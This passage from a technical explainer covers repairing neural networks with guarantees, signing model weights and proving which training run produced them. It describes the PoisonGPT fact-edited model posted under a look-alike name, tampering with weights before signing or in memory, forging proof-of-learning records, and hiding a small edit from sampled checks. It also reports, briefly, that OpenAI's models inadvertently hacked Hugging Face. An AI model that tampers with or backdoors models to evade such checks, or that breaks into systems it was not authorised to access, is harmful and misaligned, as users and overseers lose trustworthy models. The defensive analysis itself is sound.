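The two equations force d1 to be 0, which breaks the first requirement. This proves that further searching is pointless, whereas a failed attempt at fine-tuning would not.

If the model also has a bias, a constant added to its output, which starts at 0 and changes by d3, the requirements become d1 + d3 ≤ −1, d2 + d3 = 0 and d1 + d2 + d3 = 0. Subtracting one equation from the other gives d1 = 0, so d3 must be −1 or lower and d2 must equal −d3. The smallest total change, |d1| + |d2| + |d3|, is 2, with d2 = 1 and d3 = −1. The repaired model computes 2x1 + 4x2 − 1, which gives the required outputs of 1, 3 and 5.

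This repair is correct and minimal, and it preserves both listed outputs, but it adds x2 − 1 to every output. The change is zero only where x2 is 1, which is the line through the two preserved inputs. The output on (0, 0) falls from 0 to −1, and the output on (0, 10) rises from 30 to 39. Adding (0, 0) to the preserved list would again leave the program with no solution.

The size of a weight change is also a poor guide to its effects. If no outputs had to be preserved, the engineer could lower either the first weight or the bias by 1. These changes are the same size, but lowering the bias changes every output, while lowering the first weight has no effect on outputs for inputs with x1 = 0.

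### Searching for the smallest weight change

In *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020) use a verification tool to look for the smallest weight change that repairs a network. Such a tool normally searches for an input that makes a fixed network break a rule. Goldberger and colleagues instead fix the inputs that the network gets wrong and search for weight changes that correct its outputs. They repeat the search with different limits on the size of the change to close in on the minimum.

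The method edits only one layer because, if several could change, the unknown weights would multiply one another and make the problem very difficult. Even with one layer, the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network. The exception is the output layer, where the problem becomes a linear program if the engineer measures a repair by its largest change to any single weight. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021) later extended the approach to several layers.

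Goldberger and colleagues showed that even the smallest change that alters chosen answers can make a network much less accurate on other inputs. They trained a small classifier of handwritten digits to give odd answers to 100 secret images, called watermarks, which an owner could use to recognise a copy. They then found the smallest change to the output layer that would remove some of these answers. Removing one watermark this way lowered accuracy on ordinary digits from 97 to 87 per cent on average, removing five lowered it to 59 per cent, and removing 25 to about 9 per cent.

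Part of the damage comes from how the size of a repair is measured. If only the largest change to any weight matters, altering every weight by that amount counts as no larger a repair than altering one. In one example, minimising the largest change altered almost all 1,500 weights in the output layer, whereas minimising the total change altered only one. When the total change was minimised, removing one watermark left average accuracy at 94 per cent, although the worst case was 56 per cent.

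The researchers also tried to make an ACAS Xu network obey a rule covering infinitely many situations. They corrected a known violation, used the verifier to look for another, added it to the list and repeated the process. After several days they stopped the program, which was still checking the third repair.

### Decoupled networks

In the usual kind of network, a neuron fires when its weighted sum is positive and outputs zero otherwise. As long as the same neurons fire, the output is a linear function of the input. But changing a weight can change which neurons fire, as well as the values they pass on.

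*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) describes a repair method that uses two copies of the network. The activation copy keeps the original weights and decides which neurons fire. The value copy computes the output, and the engineer edits only this copy. If Δ lists the changes to one layer of the value copy, the new output on an input x is exactly N(x) + JΔ, where N(x) is the old output and the matrix J gives the effect of each weight in that layer on the output at x. A linear program can then find the smallest repair to that layer or prove that no repair to it exists.

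A neuron that computes max(0, wx − 2) with w = 1 outputs 1 when x = 3. To make it output 4 instead, an engineer must raise w to 2. In an ordinary network, this would also make the neuron fire for x between 1 and 2. In the decoupled network, the neuron still fires only when x is above 2, but its output now jumps from 0 to 2 at that point. A repaired network can therefore give very different outputs for two almost identical inputs.

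The method can also cover infinitely many inputs. The network divides its inputs into polytopes (flat-sided regions such as line segments, polygons and boxes), and the same neurons fire throughout each one. If a linear function stays within linear limits at every corner of a polytope, it stays within them everywhere inside, so the engineer needs to constrain only the corners. The number of regions grows quickly with the number of dimensions, and Sotoudeh and Thakur worked with lines and flat slices.

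One experiment used 100 lines, each running from a clear image of a digit to a foggy version, and required the right answer at every point. This came to 16,024 corner points. Repairing one layer raised accuracy on other foggy images from 19.5 to 62.4 per cent and lowered accuracy on clear ones by 2.4 points. Fine-tuning, with the better of two settings, raised accuracy on foggy images to 79.5 per cent and lowered it on clear ones by 3.2 points, but could not guarantee the right answer at every point on the lines.

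Sotoudeh and Thakur also repaired ten flat slices of the input space of an ACAS Xu network in 21 seconds. Afterwards the network still gave correct advice in all 5,466 sampled situations that it had handled correctly before, whereas fine-tuning led to wrong advice in 650 of them. The sample does not prove that the repair preserved correct advice elsewhere. The linear program had a solution only when they repaired the last layer.

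### A patch around the fault

Fu and Li (2021) argue in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* that a repair should minimise the change in the network's outputs rather than in its weights. Their method, REASSURE, leaves the base model unchanged and adds a small patch network, which acts on the linear region around the faulty input and fades out just beyond it.

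In their example, two inputs lie between 0 and 1, the network computes max(0, x1 + 2x2 − 1) + max(0, 2x1 − x2), and the output must not exceed 2. On (0.9, 0.9) it is 2.6. Where both neurons fire, the output is 3x1 + x2 − 1, which reaches 3 at (1, 1). A linear program finds the correction p = −½x1 − ½x2, whose largest size in the region is as small as possible. To confine it, a support network computes a number g that is 1 inside the region and falls to 0 a short distance outside. The patch adds

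max(0, p + g − 1) − max(0, −p + g − 1)

to the output. This equals p when g is 1. When g is 0 it equals 0, because p is never larger than 1 in size.

Fu and Li prove that, if the patch fades quickly enough, outputs stay exactly the same in every region that does not touch the repaired one. A neighbouring region that met the specification will still meet it. This guarantee is much broader than a list of examples can give, but it does not protect correct outputs inside the repaired region. For instance, the original output of 1 on (0.5, 0.5) was already acceptable, and the patch lowers it to 0.5. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) reports that REASSURE significantly reduced a controller's performance in the regions it repaired.

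REASSURE removed all 100 watermarks from Goldberger and colleagues' digit classifier and kept its accuracy at 96.8 per cent, whereas minimal weight changes had reduced it to about 5 per cent. On another digit classifier, REASSURE corrected 100 misclassified test images and raised accuracy from 98 to 99 per cent. The test set contains 10,000 images, so the 100 corrections account for the entire gain. A patch confined to a small region preserves other behaviour well but may not correct similar mistakes elsewhere.

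For large networks, Fu and Li start the patch at an internal layer to keep the calculation manageable. The locality guarantee then applies to the network's internal states instead of its inputs, and very different images might produce similar internal states.

### Repair without adding parts

*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) describes APRNN, a tool that repairs a network without adding a patch or a second copy. APRNN sets which neurons must fire on each specified input and adds these requirements to the linear program as constraints. It can change the weights of one layer and the biases of that layer and all later ones. Any solution is a correct repair, but the program may miss repairs in which different neurons fire. A repair may therefore exist even when the program has no solution, and the smallest repair it finds may not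 be the smallest possible.

In the paper's example, a network with one input outputs 0.25 for the input −1.5 and −0.25 for the input −0.5, but the specification requires both outputs to lie between −0.1 and 0.1. The repair changes one weight from −1 to −0.4 and the output bias from −0.5 to −0.2, which makes the outputs exactly 0.1 and −0.1. But the new bias also raises the output by 0.3 for every positive input, although the specification does not cover those inputs.

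APRNN can also repair a whole polytope by making the same neurons fire at all its corners, so that the output is linear across the polytope. Tao and colleagues applied the tool to large image classifiers, including VGG19 and ResNet152. It cannot handle polytopes with too many corners. If each of the 784 pixels in a small image can vary within a range, the possible images form a box with 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, a 237-digit number.

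### Provable editing with bounds

*Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (2024), by Tao and Thakur, who also worked on APRNN, removes the need to list corners. It instead calculates bounds on the output in terms of the new weights. Suppose a model computes wx, where x can be anything from 1 to 3, and its output must not exceed 1.5. The largest output is either w or 3w, depending on the sign of w. The paper's tool, PREPARED, introduces an upper bound v on the output and requires v ≥ w, v ≥ 3w and v ≤ 1.5. If w starts at 1, the smallest valid change lowers it to 0.5. With more inputs, the number of constraints grows far more slowly than the number of corners. To keep the problem linear, the tool changes weights only in the first layer it edits and adjusts only the biases in later ones.

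Such bounds can overestimate how much the output varies. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two neurons, max(0, x1 + 6x2) and max(0, x1 − 6x2), where x1 lies between 0 and 8 and x2 between −1 and 1. Either neuron can reach 14, but they cannot both do so at once, because one needs x2 = 1 and the other x2 = −1. If the output is 1 minus a tenth of their sum, simple bounds put its minimum at −1.8, while the true minimum is −0.6. An editing method that relies on loose bounds may change the weights more than necessary or fail to find a repair that exists.

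PREPARED solved all 423 single-rule problems from a 2022 verification competition, each within 45 seconds. Two methods that combined older editors with a verifier solved 185 and 117 of them, within ten minutes per problem. The competition provides no accuracy tests, so these results do not measure how much the edits changed other behaviour.

Tao and Thakur also state that earlier work showed REASSURE to be unsound and incomplete, meaning that it can return a faulty repair or miss one that exists. This claim contradicts Fu and Li's theorems. It comes from the developers of competing methods, but anyone planning to rely on REASSURE should still check each repair separately.

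### Fairness rules and transformers

Ma and colleagues apply provable repair to individual fairness, which requires a model to treat people alike if they differ only in protected characteristics such as sex or age. For each person in a repair set, their method, PROF, considers every version of that person with different protected characteristics. It first trains the network to give these versions similar internal states, then solves an optimisation problem to adjust the last layer so that they are all guaranteed the same decision. The guarantee does not extend to whole datasets, but PROF still reduced unfair treatment across them by an average of 96 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the best competing method.

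A model that refused every applicant would also satisfy this rule, so a fairness guarantee should be paired with a requirement to preserve the model's other behaviour. In its first stage, PROF also trains on a small sample of the original data to protect accuracy, but this guarantees nothing about individual decisions.

Researchers have begun to repair transformers too. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur, 2024) guarantees that the repaired model classifies a chosen set of images correctly. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repairs BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller version of it, as text classifiers, and explicitly includes examples to preserve. It edits a 768-by-768 weight matrix just before the final layer. For each misclassified text, the correct category must outscore every other by a set margin, and for each preserved text, the original category must stay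 ahead by a smaller margin.

The output does not depend linearly on this matrix, so WARP uses a linear approximation, solves for the smallest update, recalculates the approximation and repeats. This makes the guarantee less direct than in a decoupled network, so the researchers check the final model on every listed example. In all four experiments, the final model classified every faulty and every preserved text as required.

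They then tested DistilBERT on 2,000 other reviews that it had classified correctly before the repair. The table shows how the results depended on the number of preserved examples. The last column gives accuracy on new texts that attackers had altered to mislead a model. The repair was meant to correct errors on texts of this kind.

| Preserved examples | Other reviews still correct | Accuracy on new altered texts |
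|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 79.5% |
| 50 | 52.9% | 76.9% |
| 200 | 79.8% | 72.0% |
| 800 | 91.4% | 69.0% |
| 2,400 | 95.8% | 64.3% |

With only two categories, a score of 0.8 per cent means the repair reversed nearly every answer, even though it was the smallest update the procedure could find that corrected the faults. Adding preserved examples prevented most of this damage, but even with 2,400 of them, about one in 24 of the other answers was wrong. Ordinary low-rank fine-tuning left 97.5 per cent of the other reviews correctly classified, more than WARP did with 800 preserved examples, but it fixed only 75.9 per cent of the listed faults.

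The next table shows how repairs affected the accuracy of some of the larger networks on inputs outside the repair set. The tasks differ, so the figures can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Network | Repaired inputs | Time | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled network (Sotoudeh and Thakur) | SqueezeNet, 0.7 million weights | 752 images | 8.5 minutes | 93.6% to 88.3% |
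| REASSURE (Fu and Li) | modified AlexNet, 60 million weights | 50 images | not reported | 83.1% to 81.3% |
| PREPARED (Tao and Thakur) | image classifier, 17.2 million weights | 50 images and small variations | 88 seconds | 79.2% to 75.3% |
| PREPARED (Tao and Thakur) | 12-layer BERT | 66 sentences and tiny variations | 16 minutes | 84.1% to 83.5% |
| WARP (Hsu and colleagues) | DistilBERT | 108 texts | 33 seconds | 98.2% to 91.4% |

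Decoupled repair lowered SqueezeNet's accuracy by 5.3 points, while fine-tuning on the same images lowered it by 13 to 15 points and took more than an hour. The loss for BERT was small partly because the task was easy. A verifier had already confirmed that the original model handled at least 60 of the 66 sentences correctly.

### Why large language models are harder

A linear program needs an unknown for every weight that may change, and a single matrix in a large language model can have millions of weights. Restricting the update to low rank reduces the number of unknowns, but the running time still rises quickly with rank. For DistilBERT, WARP took 33 seconds with a rank of 2 and 989 seconds with a rank of 32. Exact methods for whole regions of inputs also require piecewise-linear networks, and transformer attention is not piecewise linear.

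Preserving a language model's text output takes a huge number of constraints. Suppose the model always chooses the most probable next token from a vocabulary of 100,000. A choice stays the same only if the chosen token's score stays above the other 99,999. Preserving a 500-token answer therefore takes about 50 million constraints, and these protect only the answer to one exact prompt.

An engineer must also describe "everything else" as a set of inputs with allowed outputs. The ACAS Xu networks receive five numbers with known ranges, so an engineer can describe every situation of a certain kind by giving a range for each number. Prompts are harder to describe this way. In the BERT experiment, Tao and Thakur required the model to answer correctly when each number representing the text changed by up to 0.0001, or 0.0005 in a second test. A region this small probably contains no other sentence,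 and a paraphrase can lie far outside it.

The allowed outputs are just as hard to define. Requiring identical wording would forbid harmless rephrasing and changes that should follow from the edit. No one knows how to write a looser rule, such as "the answer must remain truthful", as a formula. Tao and Thakur acknowledge that safety rules for chatbots are hard to express formally and suggest using simpler substitutes or learning the rules from data. A proof would then show that the model obeys the substitute, which may differ from what the engineer wanted.

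Some exact constraints do work on language models. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) presents ProGrad, which controls a network's gradients, the rates at which its output changes as its input changes. Tao and Thakur tested it on Llama 3 and Qwen 3, using gradients that indicate how much each part of the input contributes to an answer. ProGrad can guarantee that a model's answer depends to a specified degree on chosen parts of a prompt. Neither ProGrad nor null-space editing can guarantee that the model's other answers stay the same.

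A repair that applies only to listed prompts can easily leave all other behaviour exactly as it was. A table of corrected answers would do this, but like GRACE, it would miss many reworded questions. To correct those too, an engineer needs a rule for deciding which prompts the repair should affect, and nobody has a formal rule for ordinary language that a proof could use.

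## What does a cryptographic signature on model weights prove?

A signature on a model's weights proves that the holder of a particular secret key endorsed those exact bytes. It does not guarantee the model's behaviour, and nobody can yet give such a guarantee for a large language model. Signing works for models of any size and takes little computation, but it does not protect against unauthorised changes made before the weights are signed or after a computer loads them.

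### Where a change can enter

When training ends, a program saves the weights from the training machines' memory to files on disk. The model also needs smaller files, such as a configuration file that describes its layers and a tokenizer that divides text into tokens. An employee, a malicious program or an intruder with a stolen password could alter any of these files before they leave the company.

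The developer may then upload the files to a public model hub, where the hub's staff or an intruder could replace them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a popular hub. A break-in does not necessarily involve altered weights, but this one shows that users cannot assume a hub's storage is secure.

TLS, the encryption that protects secure websites, stops outsiders from changing the files during the download. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, Sharif points out that this protection ends with the encrypted connection. An intruder can still alter the copy on the user's disk.

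Many users then convert the model to another file format, or compress it by storing each weight in 4 or 8 bits instead of 16. Compression changes almost every byte, so a malicious compression program can make extra changes that a simple comparison with the original file would not distinguish from the expected ones.

Finally, a computer copies the weights into the memory of its AI chips, where they may stay for weeks. A program with enough access to the machine can change them there without altering the files on disk.

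### PoisonGPT

In 2023 Mithril Security showed how easily an altered model could reach a public model hub. *PoisonGPT*, by Huynh and Hardouin, describes how they edited GPT-J, an open model that researchers often use to test fact editing. The edited model gave false information on one subject and performed as before on others, so standard benchmarks did not reveal the change. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the edited model named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon.

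The company uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI, the research group that made GPT-J. The page warned that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only. Huynh, Mithril's chief executive, thought it unlikely that anyone had used the model in a product, according to another report in the AI Incident Database. PoisonGPT is therefore evidence that such an attack is feasible, but not evidence that it has harmed anyone.

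Comparing the altered copy's hash with that of EleutherAI's own release would have exposed the change. But a user who mistook EleuterAI for the real group might have looked up the hash on the impostor's page, where it would have matched.

### Signing a model step by step

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a standard format for model signatures from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format. Signing and checking a model takes five steps:

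1. The developer's software computes a hash of every file.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret key.
4. The developer publishes the manifest and signature in a separate file alongside the model.
5. Before loading the model, the recipient's software checks the signature with the matching public key, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

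Because of the hashes, changing even one bit of a file changes the manifest. The table shows two one-character files that differ in one bit.

| Character in the file | Stored as | SHA-256 hash begins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 00110010 | d4735e3a265e16ee |
| 3 | 00110011 | 4e07408562bedb8b |

The two hashes agree in only one of the 16 positions shown, the average expected by chance. The same happens in a file of any size. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for weights, changing one bit of 0.5 can turn it into about 0.504 or into 1.7 × 10³⁸, depending on the bit. The first change would probably have no visible effect and the second would probably wreck the model, but either would make the check fail.

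The manifest protects the combination of files as well as each individual file. If a developer signed every file separately, an attacker could combine the weights of one version with the tokenizer of another, and all the signatures would still be valid. The recipient's software should also reject any file not listed in the manifest, since an attacker could otherwise add one.

RSA, an old and widely used signature method, shows how the signature itself works. Suppose a signer picks the prime numbers 3 and 11, publishes their product, 33, together with the exponent 3, and keeps the exponent 7 secret. If the manifest's hash is 5, the signer computes 5⁷ = 78,125 and divides by 33. The remainder, 14, is the signature. Anyone can check it by computing 14³ = 2,744 and dividing by 33, which leaves 5, the same as the hash. If an attacker changes the manifest so that its hash is 6, the old signature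 no longer matches.

The attacker needs the secret exponent to make a new signature, and can easily calculate it from the primes 3 and 11. Real RSA keys use a public number of 600 digits or more, and the method is safe only while nobody can factor numbers of that size.

### Checking part of a large model

An OMS manifest is a flat list of files, so the recipient has to read a whole file to check it. A Merkle tree lets a computer check a small piece of a model without reading the rest. This is useful when, for example, many machines each load a different part of the weights.

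To build the tree, the developer cuts the model into pieces and hashes each one, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. Repeating this eventually leaves a single hash, called the root, and the developer signs only that. For four pieces, A, B, C and D, the calculation is:

- h(AB) = hash of h(A) followed by h(B)
- h(CD) = hash of h(C) followed by h(D)
- root = hash of h(AB) followed by h(CD)

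A machine that has loaded piece C can compute h(C) itself. Given h(D) and h(AB), it can then compute h(CD) and the root, and compare the result with the signed root. Whoever supplies those two hashes does not have to be trustworthy, because passing off a false piece would require finding two different inputs with the same hash, which nobody can do in practice.

A model of 1 TiB (2⁴⁰ bytes) contains 2²⁰ pieces of 1 MiB (2²⁰ bytes) each. Pairing halves the number of hashes at each level, so reaching the root takes 20 levels. Checking one piece requires one extra hash per level, or 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, for a total of 640 bytes. A flat list of hashes for all the pieces would take 32 MiB. Doubling the size of the model doubles that list but adds only one hash to the check.

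An auditor could use the tree to check a random sample of pieces, but a sample can easily miss a small edit. A rank-one edit to a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix, with two bytes per weight, affects about 31 of the million pieces. A random sample of 1,000 pieces has about a 3 per cent chance of including one of them. To rule out tampering, the auditor has to check every piece. At 2 billion bytes per second this takes about nine minutes, and several machines can share the work.

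### Sigstore

A developer who signs with a long-lived key has to protect it for years, because a thief could use it to sign anything. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, replaces such keys with temporary ones. OMS supports several ways of managing keys, but Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends temporary keys for all models.

The signer, which may be a person or an automated training job, first proves its identity to Sigstore through an existing account, such as an email address. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties this identity to a newly created public key. The certificate lasts about ten minutes, according to Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*. The signer uses the matching secret key once and throws it away. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log, so people can later confirm that the signer made the signature while the certificate was valid.

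To verify a model, the user must state whose signature they expect. If PoisonGPT's makers had signed their model with their own account, the check would have failed for anyone who entered EleutherAI's identity, but succeeded for anyone who was fooled by the name and entered the impostor's identity.

An insider with access to a company's signing account can still produce a valid signature, and Sigstore's log only makes that signature visible to anyone who looks. The company has to monitor the log and warn its users when an unexpected entry appears. Sigstore's developers therefore overstate the protection when they write that the log prevents a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them.

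Users also have to trust Sigstore's own software. In November 2026 Chainguard, a security company, found a flaw in how Sigstore handled Ed25519, a signature method based on points on an elliptic curve. In Ed25519, a signature is a pair (R, s), and the verifier checks that

sB = R + hA.

Here B is a fixed public point, A is the signer's public key, and h is a hash that depends on the message. Sigstore accepted the curve's zero point as a public key. When A is zero, hA is zero too, so the message doesn't affect the check and one fixed signature is valid for every file. Because of how Sigstore handled timestamps, an attacker who stole a single login token could also have kept signing new files long after the ten-minute certificate expired. Sigstore's maintainers released fixes on the day Chainguard reported the problem.

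### Who signs and checks models

The tools for signing models are fairly new. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced version 1.0 of the main software package, released in April 2025, and the OMS specification followed in June. The page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released that October, still listed the software as alpha, a label for early versions.

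The project's contributors include people at Google, NVIDIA, Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Intel and Red Hat. But neither the OMS announcement nor Sigstore's gives figures for how many published models are signed or how many users check the signatures.

Adoption may depend on making signing and verification automatic. Google planned to build signing into model hubs' upload process and into training frameworks. Under Sigstore's proposal, a framework would sign a model whenever the training program saved it, leaving little time for anyone to alter the files first. A hub would check the signature on upload and show the result on the model's page.

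Users could then check the model themselves or rely on the hub. Relying on the hub is more convenient, but an intruder who can replace a model there may also be able to change the displayed result of the check. Users who check for themselves also need to reject unsigned models, because an attacker can remove the signature from an altered copy. Rejecting all unsigned models is impractical while many legitimate ones are unsigned.

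### Before signing and after loading

A valid signature is no evidence that the training was sound, or that nobody altered the weights or planted a backdoor before signing. Showing that the weights came from a particular training run requires evidence about the training itself.

A signature also does not show that a model is the latest version. If a developer fixes a dangerous fault and releases a new model, an attacker who controls a download site can keep supplying the old one, whose signature is still valid. Users can guard against this by checking the version number or the current manifest, but they need a trustworthy source for that information.

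If a program verifies a file and then opens it again to load it, an intruder may be able to swap the file in between. The program can prevent this by reading the file into protected memory, then checking and loading that same copy. A signature cannot detect later changes to the weights in memory. It also cannot show a remote customer which model a company is running, so some companies use hardware attestation for that purpose.

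### Converted and compressed copies

Converting a model changes its hash even if every weight stays the same. The developer's signature will not match the converted copy, and the user cannot tell from the failed check whether the model was honestly converted or tampered with. Compression can also produce identical files from two different originals, so a compressed file may not identify which one it came from. For example, rounding weights to the nearest quarter turns both 0.52 and 0.60 into 0.5.

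A converted copy therefore needs its own signature, preferably on a record that lists:

- the hash of the original manifest
- the program that made the conversion, its version and its settings
- the hash of the new manifest

If the program always produces the same output from the same input, anyone with the original can repeat the conversion and compare hashes. Otherwise users have to trust whoever signed the record. For example, when a hobbyist publishes a compressed version of a large company's model, only the hobbyist's signature covers the files that people run, because the company signed only the original.

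Existing formats only partly meet this need. Sharif notes that CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for documenting a model's history, do not cryptographically verify what they record. OMS has a section for extra information, but it was not yet supported when Maruseac and colleagues introduced the specification. They planned to add details such as the sources of the training data, the model's version and the hardware used.

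### Signatures that have to last

People may use a model for many years after its developer signs it, so the signature method has to remain secure for that long. RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and elliptic-curve signatures depend on the difficulty of finding a secret number a from the points B and aB. A sufficiently large quantum computer could solve both problems. Post-quantum cryptography uses other mathematics meant to withstand such a computer, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first standards for it in 2024.

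AI research has made the move to these standards more urgent. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies will move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

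The US National Security Agency (NSA) had already responded to the discoveries. On 2 December, it urged those who run the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" the change, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026) concludes that the weakness probably affects 256-bit elliptic curves, because the NSA tells organisations to look for these curves, including Ed25519, but does not name RSA. This inference is plausible but uncertain. The NSA describes the methods on its list as ones missing from its existing approved sets, so the list might have looked much the same without a new discovery. If Valsorda is right, some Sigstore signatures are affected, because the flaw that Chainguard found shows that Sigstore accepted Ed25519 keys.

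On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed recent results reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Anthropic had recently published papers on lattice cryptography, the kind of mathematics behind NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, ML-DSA. The joint statement describes the unnamed weaknesses as unrelated to those papers. The explicit public assurance that these weaknesses do not break the standards therefore comes mainly from the two companies, although the NSA's advice to adopt post-quantum cryptography supports it.

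A weakness in signatures would not make hashes unreliable. NIST plans to keep approving symmetric methods, which include hash functions such as SHA-256, if they offer at least 128 bits of security, according to slides by Regenscheid (2026). Someone who recorded a model's hash from a trustworthy source could still use it to detect any change, but the signature would no longer prove that the hash came from the developer.

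Suppose a developer signs a model in 2026 with a method that an attacker learns to break in 2030. The attacker could then alter the model, forge a signature on the new manifest and date it 2026. Users could not tell the forgery from the original by the signature alone. An entry in a public log from before 2030 would help, but only if the attacker could not also forge the log's records.

The developer can prevent this by signing the same manifest again with ML-DSA before the old method fails. The weights and their hashes don't change. ML-DSA signatures are longer (at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519), but the difference is negligible for files of many gigabytes.

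Replacing everything around the signature is harder, because the certificates and logs that support it also need post-quantum methods, and users' software must stop accepting the old ones. While the software accepts both kinds of signature, an attacker can forge the weaker kind. Valsorda makes the same point about authentication in general, and suggests RSA with 3,072-bit keys or the larger P-384 elliptic curve as a temporary measure where ML-DSA is not yet available.

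Official timetables were slower than this new urgency requires. Coker (2026), in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*, reports that US agencies must use post-quantum signatures on their most important systems by the end of 2031, a year after they must use post-quantum methods to exchange encryption keys. Encryption comes first because spies can record messages now and decrypt them later. For other systems, NIST's October 2026 plan discourages the older methods after 2030 and disallows them after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). In its December statement, NIST told organisations to speed up their plans.

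Post-quantum methods can also fail. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that researchers using an AI model had significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that no production system was using. A cautious developer could sign each manifest with two methods based on different mathematics and ask users to check both signatures. An attacker would then have to break both methods to forge a release.

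Some models will have nobody to sign them again because the developer has closed or lost interest. A hub or archive could sign a statement that it held files with a certain hash on a certain date. Users would have to trust that hub or archive about where the files came from, but they could detect any change made after that date.

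## Can a developer prove which training run produced the weights?

A developer can keep records that let someone else check a training run, but nobody has yet proved a complete run at the scale of a leading commercial model. To prove a run, the developer has to show that running a stated program on stated data, from stated starting weights, produces exactly the weights it released. The program includes settings such as the learning rate, and the data includes the order of the examples, because a different order gives different weights.

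A hash of the final file cannot show which training run produced the weights, because it depends only on the file's contents. In the two-weight model, one training step on (1, 0) changes the weights from (2, 3) to (1, 3). Someone who typed a 1 over the 2 would produce the same file and the same hash. A signature would show who endorsed the file, but not how the weights were produced. The developer can publish hashes of the program, data and starting weights before training begins. This prevents later substitutions, but it doesn't connect those inputs to the final weights, so the verifier also needs evidence about the training steps in between.

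### Proof of learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed a record of those steps. One of their aims was to help the owner of a stolen model prove that they had trained it, since a thief would have the weights but not their history. The scheme works as follows:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the weights. Each saved copy is called a checkpoint. The developer also records the settings, which examples each step used and a hash of those examples.
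2. The developer encrypts this record for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a date.
3. The verifier checks where the starting weights came from.
4. For each pass through the data, the verifier finds the pairs of consecutive checkpoints between which the weights changed most.
5. The verifier loads the first checkpoint of each pair, repeats the training steps on the same examples and compares the result with the second. The proof passes if the distance between them is no more than a tolerance, δ.

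The verifier concentrates on the largest changes because honest training usually moves the weights in small steps. A forger who joins two unrelated sets of weights has to include a large jump somewhere.

The starting weights matter because a thief could train a stolen model a little further and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky random start. If the developer says the start was random, the verifier uses a statistical test to check that the starting weights follow the claimed distribution. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, one network failed this test after an average of seven training steps and another after one, when both were barely better than guessing. If training began from an existing model, that model needs its own proof. A company that fine-tunes an open model can therefore prove the whole history only if the original developer also kept a record.

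Checkpoints take up a lot of space. For a model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each, 10,000 checkpoints would fill 1.4 million gigabytes.

### Why a rerun gives different weights

Different chips divide additions among their processors in different ways, so their rounding errors differ. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example in which the difference remains even after rounding from 32 bits to 16. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so small differences carry forward and can grow.

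Jia and colleagues measured the effect by training an image classifier twice with the same starting weights, data order and settings. The two final sets of weights were about 96 per cent as far apart as those of two independently trained models. When they repeated one step at a time from saved weights, the figure was only 0.1 per cent. Software settings that remove some of the randomness reduced the 96 per cent to 57, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. These settings did not reduce the difference on a larger network.

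The verifier therefore has to rerun short segments and allow a tolerance larger than the differences that hardware causes but smaller than the distance between unrelated models. But the verifier accepts any deviation within that tolerance, whatever its cause. Suppose the tolerance in the two-weight model is 0.01 per segment. A dishonest developer could lower the first weight by 0.01 in each of 100 segments, moving it from 2 to 1 without failing a check, unless the honest training steps pushed it back. Later research, including *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), found that a dishonest party can forge proofs that pass.

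### How many segments to check

Rerunning every segment takes about as much compute as the original training, so verifiers usually check a sample. If m of a run's N segments are false and the verifier checks k at random, the chance of missing every false one is about (1 − m/N)ᵏ. The table gives the results for 300 checks on a run with 10,000 segments.

| False segments | Chance that 300 checks miss them all |
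|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 100 | 5% |
| 1,000 | less than one in a trillion |

Sampling is effective against a developer who skipped much of the training or used undeclared data throughout. It is poor protection against a single false segment, because the verifier would need to check 9,500 segments to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. A developer could insert a ROME edit within one segment. Checking the segments with the largest weight changes, as Jia and colleagues do, helps only if the edit is large compared with ordinary training steps.

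The developer must also commit to the whole record before learning which segments the verifier will check. Otherwise, it could falsify the segments that won't be checked.

### Testing for the claimed data

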